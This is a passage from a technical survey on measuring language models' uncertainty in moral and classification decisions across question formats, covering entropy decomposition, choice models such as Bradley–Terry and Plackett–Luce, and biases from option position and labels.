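In practice, fillers usually get a little probability. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, asked the typed decision model Jev to classify messages by intent and added labels from unrelated subjects to the list of options. With 255 options, these fillers received 6.8% of the probability. If two real options split the remaining 93.2% evenly and the fillers share their 6.8% evenly, the raw entropy is 1.83 bits and the normalized entropy is 0.23.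 Without the fillers, an even split between the two real options would give a raw entropy of 1 bit and a normalized entropy of 1, so adding fillers raises the raw entropy and lowers the normalized entropy even though the real options remain equally likely.

An *effective number of options*, calculated as 2 to the power of the entropy in bits, avoids dividing by the length of the list. An even split between two options gives 2, however many unused options are on the list. With the padding described above, it gives 3.6, because entropy is sensitive to many small probabilities. *A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) pairs it with another effective number, 1/Σpᵢ², which gives more weight to the likely options and comes to 2.3, much closer to the two options that matter. But neither number makes a ranking comparable with a choice. In the main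 example, the entropy-based number is 1.9 for the comparison, 2.8 for the choice and 5.4 for the ranking.

### Converting answers into pairwise probabilities

It is usually better to calculate the same probability from every format, such as the probability of preferring the police to stopping the boy. For a sample of rankings, this is the share in which the police come before stopping the boy. In the example, three of the six orders qualify, and their probabilities sum to 0.300 + 0.200 + 0.125 = 0.625. The comparison gives the same probability, so the entropy is 0.95 bits in both formats.

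Pairwise probabilities also take fewer samples to estimate. The entropy measured from 20 rankings of five options can't exceed log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits, even if all 120 orders are equally likely and the true entropy is 6.9 bits. The same sample gives 20 observations for each of the ten pairs. But the pairs are not independent, so adding their entropies overstates the uncertainty of the ranking. The three pairs in the example have a total entropy of 2.79 bits, which is more than a ranking of three options can have.

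A choice among three options is harder to convert. If the model picks the police in 50% of runs and stopping the boy in 30%, dividing 0.5 by their total of 0.8 gives 0.625 again. This works only if removing the third option would leave the ratio of the other two unchanged, which may not be true.

For ratings, one can calculate how often a random rating of one action would exceed a random rating of the other. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* calls this the *probability of superiority* and scores it as P(X₁ > X₂) − P(X₁ < X₂), from −1 to 1. To get a probability from 0 to 1, one can count ties as half:

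P(1 over 2) = P(X₁ > X₂) + ½ P(X₁ = X₂).

Suppose a model rates calling the police at 8 or 6 with equal probability, and stopping the boy at 7 or 6 with equal probability. If the ratings are independent, calling the police scores higher in 50% of cases, ties in 25% and scores lower in 25%. Counting ties as half, the probability for calling the police is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625.

This conversion counts only variation in the ratings as uncertainty. A model that always rates the police at 7 and stopping the boy at 6 gets a probability of 1, although the difference is small and a direct comparison might well give 60/40.

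### Fitting strengths to the answers

The worked example started with known strengths. In practice, researchers have to estimate them from answers, and there are three standard models for this.

| Model | Formula | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, for pairs | P(i over j) = vᵢ/(vᵢ + vⱼ) | Each option has one strength, the same against every rival |
| Plackett–Luce, for choices and rankings | Product of successive choices, as above | The ratio of two options' probabilities is the same in every list |
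| Thurstone, for pairs | P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/√(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)) | Each option's utility varies independently, with a normal distribution |

In Thurstone's formula, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an option's utility, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Researchers usually fit Bradley–Terry, the two-option case of Plackett–Luce, by choosing the strengths that make the observed answers most probable. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes that this method treats all the comparisons as independent.

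In all three models, each option has a fixed utility plus random noise, and the option with the highest total wins. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that noise with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, produces Plackett–Luce, while normal noise produces Thurstone. The fitted values are on different scales, so it makes sense to convert them to probabilities before comparing them. For example, a 62.5% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.51 between the natural logarithms of two Bradley–Terry strengths, but a gap of 0.45 between two Thurstone utilities with variances of 1.

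Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted the Thurstone model to the answers of 23 language models about 500 possible states of the world. They asked each model which of two states it preferred, averaged the answers over both orders of the options, and estimated a separate variance for each state. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead fixed every variance at 1. That leaves fewer numbers to estimate, but the fit can then explain an uncertain comparison only by giving the two items similar utilities. With separate variances, it can also explain the uncertainty by giving one of the items a large variance.

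Plackett–Luce assumes *Luce's choice axiom*, under which the odds between two options don't depend on the other options available. Rajput and colleagues tested this on Jev by comparing the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival before and after adding a third label. Every kind of added label shifted the odds by more than they varied between runs. The typical shift in the natural log-odds was 0.20 to 0.52. A shift of that size toward the preferred option would raise a 62.5% preference to between 67% and 74%.

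Near-duplicates are a known problem for the axiom, which *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) traces to a 1960 review by the economist Gérard Debreu. The axiom implies that adding a copy of one option takes probability from every other option. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the correct label should have fallen from 0.66 to about 0.49 under the axiom. It fell only to 0.64, because the paraphrase took most of its probability from the label it copied. Strengths fitted to one list may therefore be wrong for another. Kev-4B, an open model that scores each option separately, kept the odds almost constant, so the axiom is a reasonable assumption for systems of that kind.

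Plackett–Luce also can't represent two opposed views, because its probabilities have a single peak, as *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (2026) proves. Suppose a model answers police > stop > parents half the time and the reverse half the time. The best-fitting strengths are 0.29 for police, 0.41 for stop and 0.29 for parents. They give each observed order a probability of 17%, and the remaining 66% goes to orders that never occurred. They also make stopping the boy the most likely first choice, though the model never put it first.

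Small samples cause a different problem because one option may come first in every ranking. Its best-fitting strength is then infinite, as *Modelling Time-Varying Rankings with Autoregressive and Score-Driven Dynamics* (2021) points out. The fitted entropy of the first choice is zero, as it is for any unanimous sample.

More data would make the estimated strengths more precise but would not remove the uncertainty that the strengths describe. Even if the strengths 0.5 and 0.3 were known exactly, the comparison would still have 0.95 bits of entropy. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) address estimation error in chatbot rankings based on people's votes in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*. They calculate confidence intervals for the differences in utility and leave two chatbots unordered if the data can't separate them. The same method would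 suit a ranking of options built from a model's answers.

### Measuring how far apart rankings are

Entropy treats any two different rankings as equally different. The *Kendall distance* instead counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders. The rankings police > stop > parents and stop > police > parents differ on one pair, so their distance is 1. A ranking and its reverse differ on all three pairs.

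The average distance between two independently sampled rankings is the sum of 2p(1 − p) over all pairs of options, where p is the probability that one option comes before the other. In the worked example it is 0.47 + 0.41 + 0.48 = 1.36, compared with 1.5 if all six orders were equally likely. Many papers instead report *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Its average here is 0.10, close to the zero expected from random rankings.

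Kendall distance can separate cases with the same entropy. If a model always puts the police first and randomly swaps the other two actions, its entropy is 1 bit and the average distance is 0.5. If it chooses at random between police > stop > parents and the reverse, the entropy is also 1 bit but the average distance is 1.5. However, six equally likely orders, which have higher entropy, also give an average distance of 1.5, so the distance can't replace entropy.

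The spread of each option's rank shows which options have uncertain positions in the ranking. In the worked example, calling the police comes first with a probability of 0.50, second with 0.34 and third with 0.16. Its mean rank is 1.66 with a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.82 if every rank were equally likely. For the model that only swaps the last two actions, the standard deviation is 0 for calling the police and 0.5 for each of the other two actions.

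The most useful measure depends on which part of the ranking matters. *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (2026) sampled 20 rankings of search results per query and compared each with the greedily decoded ranking. To predict the quality of the top k results, it measured how many of them the two rankings shared, ignoring their order because it didn't affect the quality score.

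The separate comparisons used to build a ranking may also contradict each other. For example, a model could prefer the police to stopping the boy, stopping the boy to telling his parents, and telling his parents to the police. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, distinguish these *circular triads* from variation in the final ranking between runs. A model could give the same circular answers every time, and the rule for combining them could produce the same ranking every time. In their tests on homelessness services and emergency patients, Llama had the fewest contradictions within a run, while Qwen's rankings agreed most between runs.

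A rank question can't reveal these contradictions, because a written order is never circular. A circle in the comparisons can arise by chance, so it doesn't prove that the underlying preferences are incoherent. If three options have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, independently sampling one comparison per pair produces a circle 21% of the time.

### Rankings written one label at a time

When a model answers "B > A > C", the probabilities for the first letter describe first place. The probabilities for the second letter are conditional on the first, because the model has already written B and is choosing from what is left. The probability of the whole ranking is therefore P(B > A > C) = P(B first) × P(A second, given B first). *Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks* (2016) notes that any distribution over rankings can be split up this way. Plackett–Luce adds the assumption that each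 option has the same strength at every step.

The entropies add up in the same way:

H(ranking) = H(first place) + Σ P(i first) × H(remaining order, given i first), summed over the options i.

A single run gives only one of these conditional entropies. With strengths of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the token entropies add up to 1.16 bits if the model writes the police first, but 0.24 bits if it writes stopping the boy first. The correct value is 1.14 bits. Calculating it without sampling requires supplying each possible beginning of the ranking and reading the probabilities that follow, which takes four passes for three options and 86 for five. Averaging the entropies over the letters would be a mistake because the last letter always has an entropy of zero.

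*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* extracts pairwise probabilities from a single written list. At each position up to the one where option i or j first appears, the method divides the probability of i by the combined probability of i and j, and it then averages these results across positions. When GPT-4o ranked chatbot responses on the MT-Bench benchmark, this gave a mean squared error of 0.133, compared with 0.168 for treating the written order as certain, and accuracy hardly changed.

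*FIRST* (2024) goes further and takes the entire ranking from the scores for the first label. This is much faster, but the model is trained to make these scores put the documents in the right order, so they don't necessarily give the right probability for each place.

### Ties and forced answers

Ties are common with ratings because models use few of the available numbers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 rated responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. When GPT-5 was asked to compare the responses in 3,662 tied pairs where the reference scores favored one, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Counting each tie as a 50/50 preference would therefore have greatly overstated its indecision.

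Dropping ties changes the result too. In the earlier rating example, it raises the preference for calling the police from 0.625 to 0.667. A third approach is to keep ties as a separate outcome. Bradley–Terry has no room for them, but *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) recommends models that do, such as the *Davidson model*, which adds a parameter ν for how common ties are:

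P(tie) = ν√(vᵢvⱼ) / (vᵢ + vⱼ + ν√(vᵢvⱼ)).

Ties are then most likely between options of similar strength. Allowing ties also adds a third possible answer, which raises the maximum entropy of a comparison from 1 to 1.58 bits.

Some prompts rule out ties. Mazeika and colleagues told models to respond with only "A" or "B", which makes the answers easy to count but records reluctant and firm choices the same way. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) raises the same objection to surveys of people. It examined interviews with 20 participants who had to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and 18 showed signs of indecision that their recorded choices left out.

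The treatment of refusals also affects the measured entropy. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counted each unreadable answer as half a vote for each option, much as the moral survey did. If a model chooses to call the police in five runs and declines to answer in five others, the entropy is 0.81 bits under this rule and zero if the analyst drops the refusals.

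## How much of the uncertainty comes from the question and how much from its format?

When every format gives a probability for the same decision, such as calling the police, we can average those probabilities and compute the entropy of the average. This *pooled entropy* measures how uncertain the decision is when we don't know which format the question will come in. It can be high because the model is undecided in every format, or because the formats lead to opposite decisions, as in the earlier example of a model that reverses its answer. To tell these cases apart, we need to split the pooled entropy into a part that arises within the formats and a part that arises between them.

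### Splitting the pooled entropy

Let p_z(a) be the probability of option a in format z. With m formats of equal weight, the average probability of the option is

p̄(a) = (1/m) Σ p_z(a), summed over the formats z.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one format is from this average:

KL(p_z, p̄) = Σ p_z(a) log₂ [p_z(a) / p̄(a)], summed over the options a.

It is zero if the format's probabilities equal the average, and positive otherwise. Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, the divergence is also

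KL(p_z, p̄) = −H(p_z) − Σ p_z(a) log₂ p̄(a).

The next step is to average both sides over the formats. The first term on the right becomes minus the average within-format entropy. In the second term, log₂ p̄(a) is the same for every format and the average of p_z(a) is p̄(a), so the term becomes the entropy of p̄, which is the pooled entropy. Rearranging gives

pooled entropy = average within-format entropy + format disagreement,

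where the format disagreement is the average divergence. Its usual name is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the formats. It is never negative, so the pooled entropy is never below the average within-format entropy. It also equals the *mutual information* between the format and the decision, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the decision, in bits, from learning the format.

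| Probability of calling the police | Pooled entropy | Average within-format entropy | Format disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every format | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.95 in half the formats, 0.05 in the others | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 0.95 in every format | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |

Pooled entropy is 1 bit both for a model that splits evenly in every format and for a model that reverses a 95/5 preference in half of them. Knowing the format removes 0.71 bits of that uncertainty for the model that reverses and none for the model that splits evenly. Someone who uses only one format gets a firm answer from the model that reverses, and can't tell that another format would have produced the opposite one.

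The largest possible disagreement depends on the number of formats and options. With two options and an even number of formats, it is 1 bit, reached when half the formats always give one answer and half always give the other. With three formats it is 0.92 bits, because at least two of them must give the same answer. Values from studies with different numbers of formats or options are therefore not directly comparable.

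The format's share of the uncertainty also depends on the measure used. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same kind of split exists for any concave measure. For two options, one such measure is p(1 − p), and the disagreement is then the variance of p across the formats. For the model that reverses its 95/5 preference, the pooled value is 0.25, the value within each format is 0.0475, and the variance is 0.2025. The format therefore accounts for 81% of the uncertainty by this measure, compared with 71% by entropy.

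### How the weights change the result

Equal weights depend on which formats the analyst happened to write, so they aren't neutral. Suppose a model's probability of calling the police is 0.95 in the A/B and Repeat formats and 0.05 in the Compare format. The table shows the result under three sets of weights.

| Weights | Pooled probability of calling the police | Pooled entropy | Average within-format entropy | Format disagreement |
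|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each template (direct 2/3, compare 1/3) | 0.65 | 0.93 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.65 bits |
| Equal for each type of question (direct 1/2, compare 1/2) | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Mostly direct (direct 4/5, compare 1/5) | 0.77 | 0.78 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.49 bits |

The model behaves the same way throughout. When each template has equal weight, direct questions count double only because there are two direct templates. The within-format part stays the same here because every format has the same entropy. If the model were less certain in the Compare format, giving that format more weight would also raise the within-format part.

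Scherrer and colleagues point out that a natural set of weights would require a model of how typical users ask questions. They leave the choice to the analyst, and weighted every form equally in their own survey. A developer whose product uses only the A/B form could reasonably give that form all the weight. The disagreement would then be zero by definition, even if the decision would differ in any other form.

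The split also assumes that all the formats pose the same question. Scherrer and colleagues treat their templates as equivalent in meaning, but "Which of the following would you do?" and "Do you prefer this action over that one?" differ slightly in meaning, because a person might do something reluctantly. The split counts any such difference between templates as format disagreement.

### The moral survey of 2023

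Scherrer and colleagues applied these measures to moral choices in 2023. They tested 28 models, ranging from one with 80 million parameters to GPT-4. All of these models are now old, so the results are best read as a record of past models. The survey had 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. For the ambiguous scenarios, the researchers wrote 100 dilemmas by hand and had an OpenAI model generate more from these examples. They put each scenario in six forms and sampled five answers per form for clear scenarios (30 per scenario) and ten per form for ambiguous ones (60 per scenario).

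The paper uses its own names for the measures:

| Term in the survey | Term used here |
|---|---|
| Action likelihood | Option probability |
| Action entropy | Entropy of the decision in one format |
| Marginal action likelihood | Option probability averaged over formats |
| Marginal action entropy | Pooled entropy |
| QF-E (average question-form-specific action entropy) | Average within-format entropy |
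| QF-C (question-form consistency) | 1 minus the format disagreement |

With equal weights and entropies in bits, the marginal action entropy is therefore QF-E + 1 − QF-C.

In the clear scenarios, most models strongly favored the action that the human annotators preferred. Six of the smallest models in the survey had unusually high pooled entropy. Three came from OpenAI (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001), one from Google (flan-T5-small) and two from BigScience (BLOOMZ with 560 million and 1.1 billion parameters). Pooled entropy alone would have put all six in one group, but the decomposition showed that they were uncertain for different reasons. The OpenAI models were fairly certain within each question form but inconsistent between forms, while the Google and BigScience models were uncertain within each form and fairly consistent between them.

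When the researchers read the inconsistent answers, they found that both the order of the options and the template made a difference. They suspected that fine-tuning caused the differences between templates, because questions like A/B and Repeat are more common in the training data than questions like Compare.

Most models were uncertain in the ambiguous scenarios. Seven, including GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and PaLM 2, were more decided, with an average pooled entropy of about 0.7 bits. Scherrer and colleagues describe this as roughly an 80/20 split. But differences between question forms can also produce a pooled entropy of about that size. A model that always picks one action in five of the six forms and always picks the other in the sixth has a pooled entropy of 0.65 bits, even though its answers never vary within a form.

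The evidence of a real preference is stronger for some of these models. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models were certain and consistent, and their pooled probabilities across the ambiguous scenarios had pairwise correlations of at least 0.75. Template wording alone seems unlikely to make models from three companies favor the same actions. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave the models these leanings.

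Most models in the survey were certain of their answers, but only some of these were consistent across question formats. According to the paper, the certain but inconsistent models are hard to interpret, because their answers look definite but change with the form of the question. These models' answers also disagreed across formats about as much in clear scenarios as in ambiguous ones. This suggests that the disagreement depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the question, so a model's inconsistency on easy questions may be a useful warning about its answers to hard ones.

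The labels "certain" and "consistent" depend on cutoffs, which Scherrer and colleagues set at the lenient levels of 0.7 bits of within-format entropy and 0.4 bits of disagreement. A model that picks an action with a probability of 0.84 in half of the forms and 0.16 in the other half has 0.63 bits of within-format entropy and 0.37 bits of disagreement. It therefore counts as both certain and consistent, even though it prefers a different action in each half.

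In the appendix's separate comparison of the three templates, a large majority of the models had higher within-format entropy on Compare than on A/B or Repeat, for both sets of scenarios. A bias toward "yes" would not by itself explain this, because a model that answers "yes" 90% of the time whichever action comes first has an entropy of only 0.47 bits in each order. The bias appears instead as 0.53 bits of disagreement between the two orders. The appendix does not explain the higher entropy. The suggestion about fine-tuning is about the inconsistency between templates, though unfamiliarity with the Compare form could plausibly explain both.

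### What refusals and small samples do to the numbers

The survey scores a form without any valid answer as 0.5, which can create uncertainty that isn't in any of the model's decisions. Suppose a model calls the police in every answer to the A/B and Repeat forms but refuses every Compare question. The two Compare forms then have an entropy of 1 bit each, and the other four forms have none. The average within-format entropy is 0.33 bits, the disagreement is 0.32 bits and the pooled entropy is 0.65 bits, even though the model never chose the other action.

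The rule also lets a single response move the entropy from its minimum to its maximum. If a model refuses nine times out of ten in one format and calls the police once, the estimated probability of calling is 1 and the entropy is zero. If it refuses all ten times, the entropy is 1 bit. A better method is to count refusal as a third outcome. The model that refuses only the Compare questions then has no within-format entropy and 0.92 bits of disagreement between formats, which is correct because its behavior is completely predictable once the format is known.

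This probably mattered little for most models in the survey, since invalid answers were around 1% or less. But five models refused ambiguous scenarios relatively often, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and PaLM 2, which the survey described as more decided than most. For them, the rule would have made the measured preferences weaker than the actual ones.

Entropy estimates from small samples are biased downward, which also distorts the split, even if the model always answers. Each form's entropy is estimated from five answers and the pooled entropy from 30, so the within-format part is underestimated more than the pooled entropy, and the difference between them overstates the disagreement. The table gives the average estimates for models that behave identically in all six forms, so the true disagreement is zero.

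| True split in every form | Samples per form | True within-format entropy | Average estimate | Average apparent disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 5 | 1 bit | 0.83 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 50/50 | 10 | 1 bit | 0.92 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 95/5 | 5 | 0.29 bits | 0.17 bits | 0.09 bits |

The large-sample formula for the bias of an entropy gives a rough size for the effect. With K options, m formats and M samples per format, each within-format entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/(2M) nats and the pooled entropy by about (K − 1)/(2mM) nats. The apparent disagreement is the difference:

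(K − 1)(m − 1) / (2mM) nats.

For two options, six forms and five samples per form, the formula gives 0.083 nats, or 0.12 bits. The exact average is a little higher, at 0.14 bits, because the formula is less accurate for such small samples. A more direct check is to shuffle the answers at random among the forms, keeping the number per form the same, then recompute the disagreement, and repeat this many times. If the original disagreement is no larger than in the shuffled data, it may be only noise.

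Sampling noise does not explain the survey's inconsistent models, because their disagreement was above 0.4 bits, well over what noise alone would produce on average. Noise has more effect on the label "certain". Scherrer and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.7 bits because it corresponds to about an 80/20 split. But a model that splits 70/30 in every form has a true entropy of 0.88 bits, and its estimate from five samples averages only 0.71 bits. For the clear scenarios, the cutoff was therefore closer to a 70/30 split than to 80/20.

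### Newer models decide more firmly

Later studies suggest that models have become more decided on moral dilemmas, including ones that divide people. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 scenarios adapted from the ambiguous half of the 2023 survey. In each scenario, exactly one action broke a moral rule. They kept the survey's three templates, two orders and ten samples per form, and turned off reasoning in the models that had it.

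For 19 of the 22 models, the median pooled probability of breaking the rule was below 0.5. Most models' probabilities also clustered toward 0 and 1, so they tended to strongly favor one choice in each scenario. The clustering was sharp for GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 70B, while the older Llama 2 7B had probabilities near the middle on many scenarios. On a subset of 108 scenarios, the pooled probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 in an average of 17% of cases for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 6.5% for models with more than 100 billion.

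Although these probabilities are pooled, extreme values still limit how much the formats can disagree. With six equally weighted forms, a complete reversal in one would keep the pooled probability between 0.17 and 0.83, so a probability of 0.95 means that the forms mostly agree. The entropy at 0.95 is 0.29 bits, and neither the uncertainty within forms nor the disagreement between them can exceed that total. A pooled probability near 0.5 may come from either source.

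The comparison with older models has two weaknesses. Sauter and Schirmer also set the probability to 0.5 for any form without a valid answer, and Llama 2 7B had by far the highest rate of refused and invalid answers, so part of its apparent indecision may come from this rule. Their scenarios exclude dilemmas in which both actions break a rule or neither does. This selection may partly explain the rise in decisiveness since the 2023 survey, but it can't explain the differences between models that answered the same questions.

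Turning reasoning on made little difference for the two models tested, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B. In the unmodified scenarios, the average change in the pooled probability of breaking the rule was at most 1.6 percentage points. But this is an average of signed changes, so larger increases and decreases could have canceled out.

The study mainly measured how models respond to morally relevant details, such as adding a good consequence of breaking the rule, describing someone's suffering more vividly, or replacing a stranger with a relative. Most of these changes raised a model's average probability of breaking the rule by 5 to 15 percentage points. Format effects can easily be that large, so there is good reason to average over formats when studying the effect of content. If the researchers had used different templates for the original and modified scenarios, they could have mistaken the effect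 of the template for the effect of the moral detail.

They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. In 60% of the scenarios, the share of people who chose to break the rule was between 0.3 and 0.7. For the GPT and Claude 4.5 models, at most 20% of the scenarios had a pooled probability in that range. But the human figure measures disagreement between people, and each person may have been quite sure. The comparison therefore shows that the models clearly favored one choice where people disagree, but not that they are less uncertain than an individual person.

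Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, come closer to measuring hesitation. They asked models and people which of two patients should receive a single available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 such pairs, 17.3% of human responses went against the majority choice. With 60 runs per model, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model answered under a fixed prompt template, so these figures measure variation within a single format.

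The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People chose it regularly across the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people did. This comparison is fairer than the one based on the majority choice, because a single person can choose the coin flip. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "I need more information" or similar options did not generally make the models indecisive. However, the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose such an option, so even expressed indecision depends partly on format.

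Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions from 132 people. Before fine-tuning, the models never chose the coin flip, which was the way to express indecision. Afterward they chose it in a substantial share of their answers, but usually not when the person had. The person had made a choice in more than 60% of the cases where a model chose the coin flip, and the models didn't choose it in more than 75% of the cases where the person did.

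Not every model is very sure of its choices. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 open models on trolley problems in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. It used 1,000 scenarios for each of nine moral dimensions, such as the age or number of the people at risk, and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the tokens "1" and "2", which stood for the two cases. Confidence differed more between models than between moral dimensions. Most Gemma models were very confident whatever the dilemma was about, while Llama models tended to be less confident.

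Kwon and colleagues use the same algebra as the format decomposition, but they average over scenarios instead of formats. Their total entropy is the entropy of the average answer across scenarios, their conditional entropy is the average entropy within a scenario, and their mutual information is the difference. This changes what the numbers mean. A model that always picks "1" in half of the scenarios and always picks "2" in the other half has 1 bit of mutual information and no conditional entropy. If the scenarios are different dilemmas, this may well be desirable, since the model is responding to what is at stake. The same split across formats of a single dilemma would mean that the model is as inconsistent as possible.

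This matters for the study's main experiment, which used *dropout* to randomly disable 5% or 10% of the attention weights while the models were answering. Dropout raised the total entropy and the mutual information but left the conditional entropy almost unchanged. At 10%, it brought 24 of the 32 models closer to people's average preferences. Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overconfidence. That is difficult to reconcile with the conditional entropy, which shows that the models were on average about as certain about each scenario as before. Their answers varied more between scenarios. Some of that variation may come from the scenarios' content and some from the random noise that dropout adds.

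The size of the improvement also depended on the format. For Llama 3.2 3B, dropout reduced the distance from human preferences by 0.28 when the prompt called the choices "Case 1" and "Case 2", but by only 0.11 when it called them "Option A" and "Option B".

### Why "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are disputed labels

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the question, and a better model could not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know, and more training or information could reduce it. The algebra doesn't justify applying these names to the two parts of the pooled entropy. The theorem of Walha and colleagues holds whatever one varies, including the model, the interpretation of the question and the format, and the meaning of each part depends on that choice.

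The standard way to use the decomposition is to ask several versions of a model the same question. If the versions disagree, their training data did not determine the answer, so the disagreement counts as epistemic. The entropy that remains within each version counts as aleatoric. Training many versions of a large language model is usually too expensive, and outsiders can't do it with a commercial one.

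Walha and colleagues describe a 2024 alternative by Hou and colleagues that varies the interpretation of the question. For example, "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could be about teams or players. The method generates a clarified question for each reading and asks the model all of them. Disagreement between the answers counts as aleatoric because it shows that the original question was ambiguous. The uncertainty that remains after clarification counts as epistemic. The formula is the same as before, but the labels are swapped. Walha and colleagues adopt this version and report that their measure detects ambiguous questions better than earlier methods did, which supports the labels when the interpretation varies.

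Neither scheme applies well to differences in format. The two readings of the baseball question have different correct answers, so a good model should answer them differently, but the A/B and Compare forms of the shoplifter dilemma are supposed to have the same answer, so disagreement between them doesn't show that the dilemma is ambiguous. Calling this disagreement epistemic is easier to justify, since an ideal model would be consistent and further training might remove the disagreement. But the model doesn't necessarily lack knowledge about the subject, since it could know the shop's policy perfectly and still handle yes/no questions badly.

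The within-format part is no easier to label. An even split between two answers in every format gives 1 bit. The split could arise because the model has never seen the shop's policy, which is clearly epistemic uncertainty, or because the dilemma has no clear answer. Distinguishing these cases requires varying the information in the prompt, not the format.

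## Why does the format change the uncertainty when the content stays the same?

A question's format can push a model toward one answer for reasons unrelated to the content of the options. Suppose the content of the shoplifter dilemma leads a model to favor calling the police at odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Suppose the model also favors the letter A, which doubles the odds of whichever action has that letter. If calling the police is option A, its odds rise to 8 to 1, its probability is 0.89 and the entropy is 0.50 bits. If it is option B, its odds fall to 2 to 1, its probability is 0.67 and the entropy is 0.92 bits. The model's preference based on content is the same in both cases.

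A push toward the preferred action lowers the entropy, and a weak push away from it raises the entropy. A strong push away from it reverses the decision and can make the entropy low again. If labeling an action A multiplied its odds by 100, the entropy would be 0.03 bits with one assignment of letters and 0.24 bits with the other, but the model would pick a different action under each assignment.

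### Letters, labels and detail

The simplest cause is a tendency to give a particular answer whatever the input. Azizi and colleagues measured this by sending models a question and its options with no text to judge. They used synthetic support tickets with two equally common answers, so a model that was always right would match its own no-text decision about half the time. Laya, an open typed decision model, matched its no-text decision on 63% of tickets when the options had meaningful names and on 52% when they were called A and B. The language model Llama-3.1-8B was an extreme case, choosing the same class for 98.6% of tickets when the options were called A and B, with an accuracy of 51%.

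Models can also favor the option with more detail. In the first version of this test, one option had a specific definition and the other was "none of the above applies". Swapping the two letters changed Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 15 percentage points. When both definitions were equally specific, the same swap changed it by 3 points. Most of the apparent preference for a letter had come from the wording of the options.

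A preference for a label can also look like a moral view. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) showed this for an earlier study of self-driving cars. That study's data distributed the groups of people at risk unevenly between the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2", so a model that merely favored one label seemed to favor certain people. With balanced data, some models chose more or less at random on several moral dimensions. Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the measured preferences. These models were from around the Llama 2 generation, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones.

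### The position of an option

When a model's answer changes after the options are reordered, the cause may be position or chance. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, separated the two by asking each of 1,700 exam questions eight times with the options in one order and eight times with them in different orders. Each option kept its identifier when it moved. They counted how often a model chose at least two different options for the same question.

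Six current language models at low reasoning effort changed their choice on a share of questions that was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with reordering than with repetition, so much of their instability was present without any change of order. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, changed its choice on 46% of questions under repetition and 51% under reordering. For two versions of Jev, the difference was 26 points, although Jev repeated its choices more consistently than any of the six. One open model built to imitate Jev gave the same answer in all eight repetitions of every question, but lost 23% of its initially correct answers under reordering.

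These changes barely show in accuracy because gains and losses nearly cancel out. When Song and colleagues reversed the order of the options, Jev 1.14 lost 113 correct answers and gained 120. Position also mattered more on hard questions. On one of the two exam sets, Jev changed its choice across the eight orders on about 30% of easy questions and more than 60% of hard ones. This is expected if position affects the choice mainly when the content does little to help the model decide, although the hard questions also covered different subjects.

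### Several wordings of one answer

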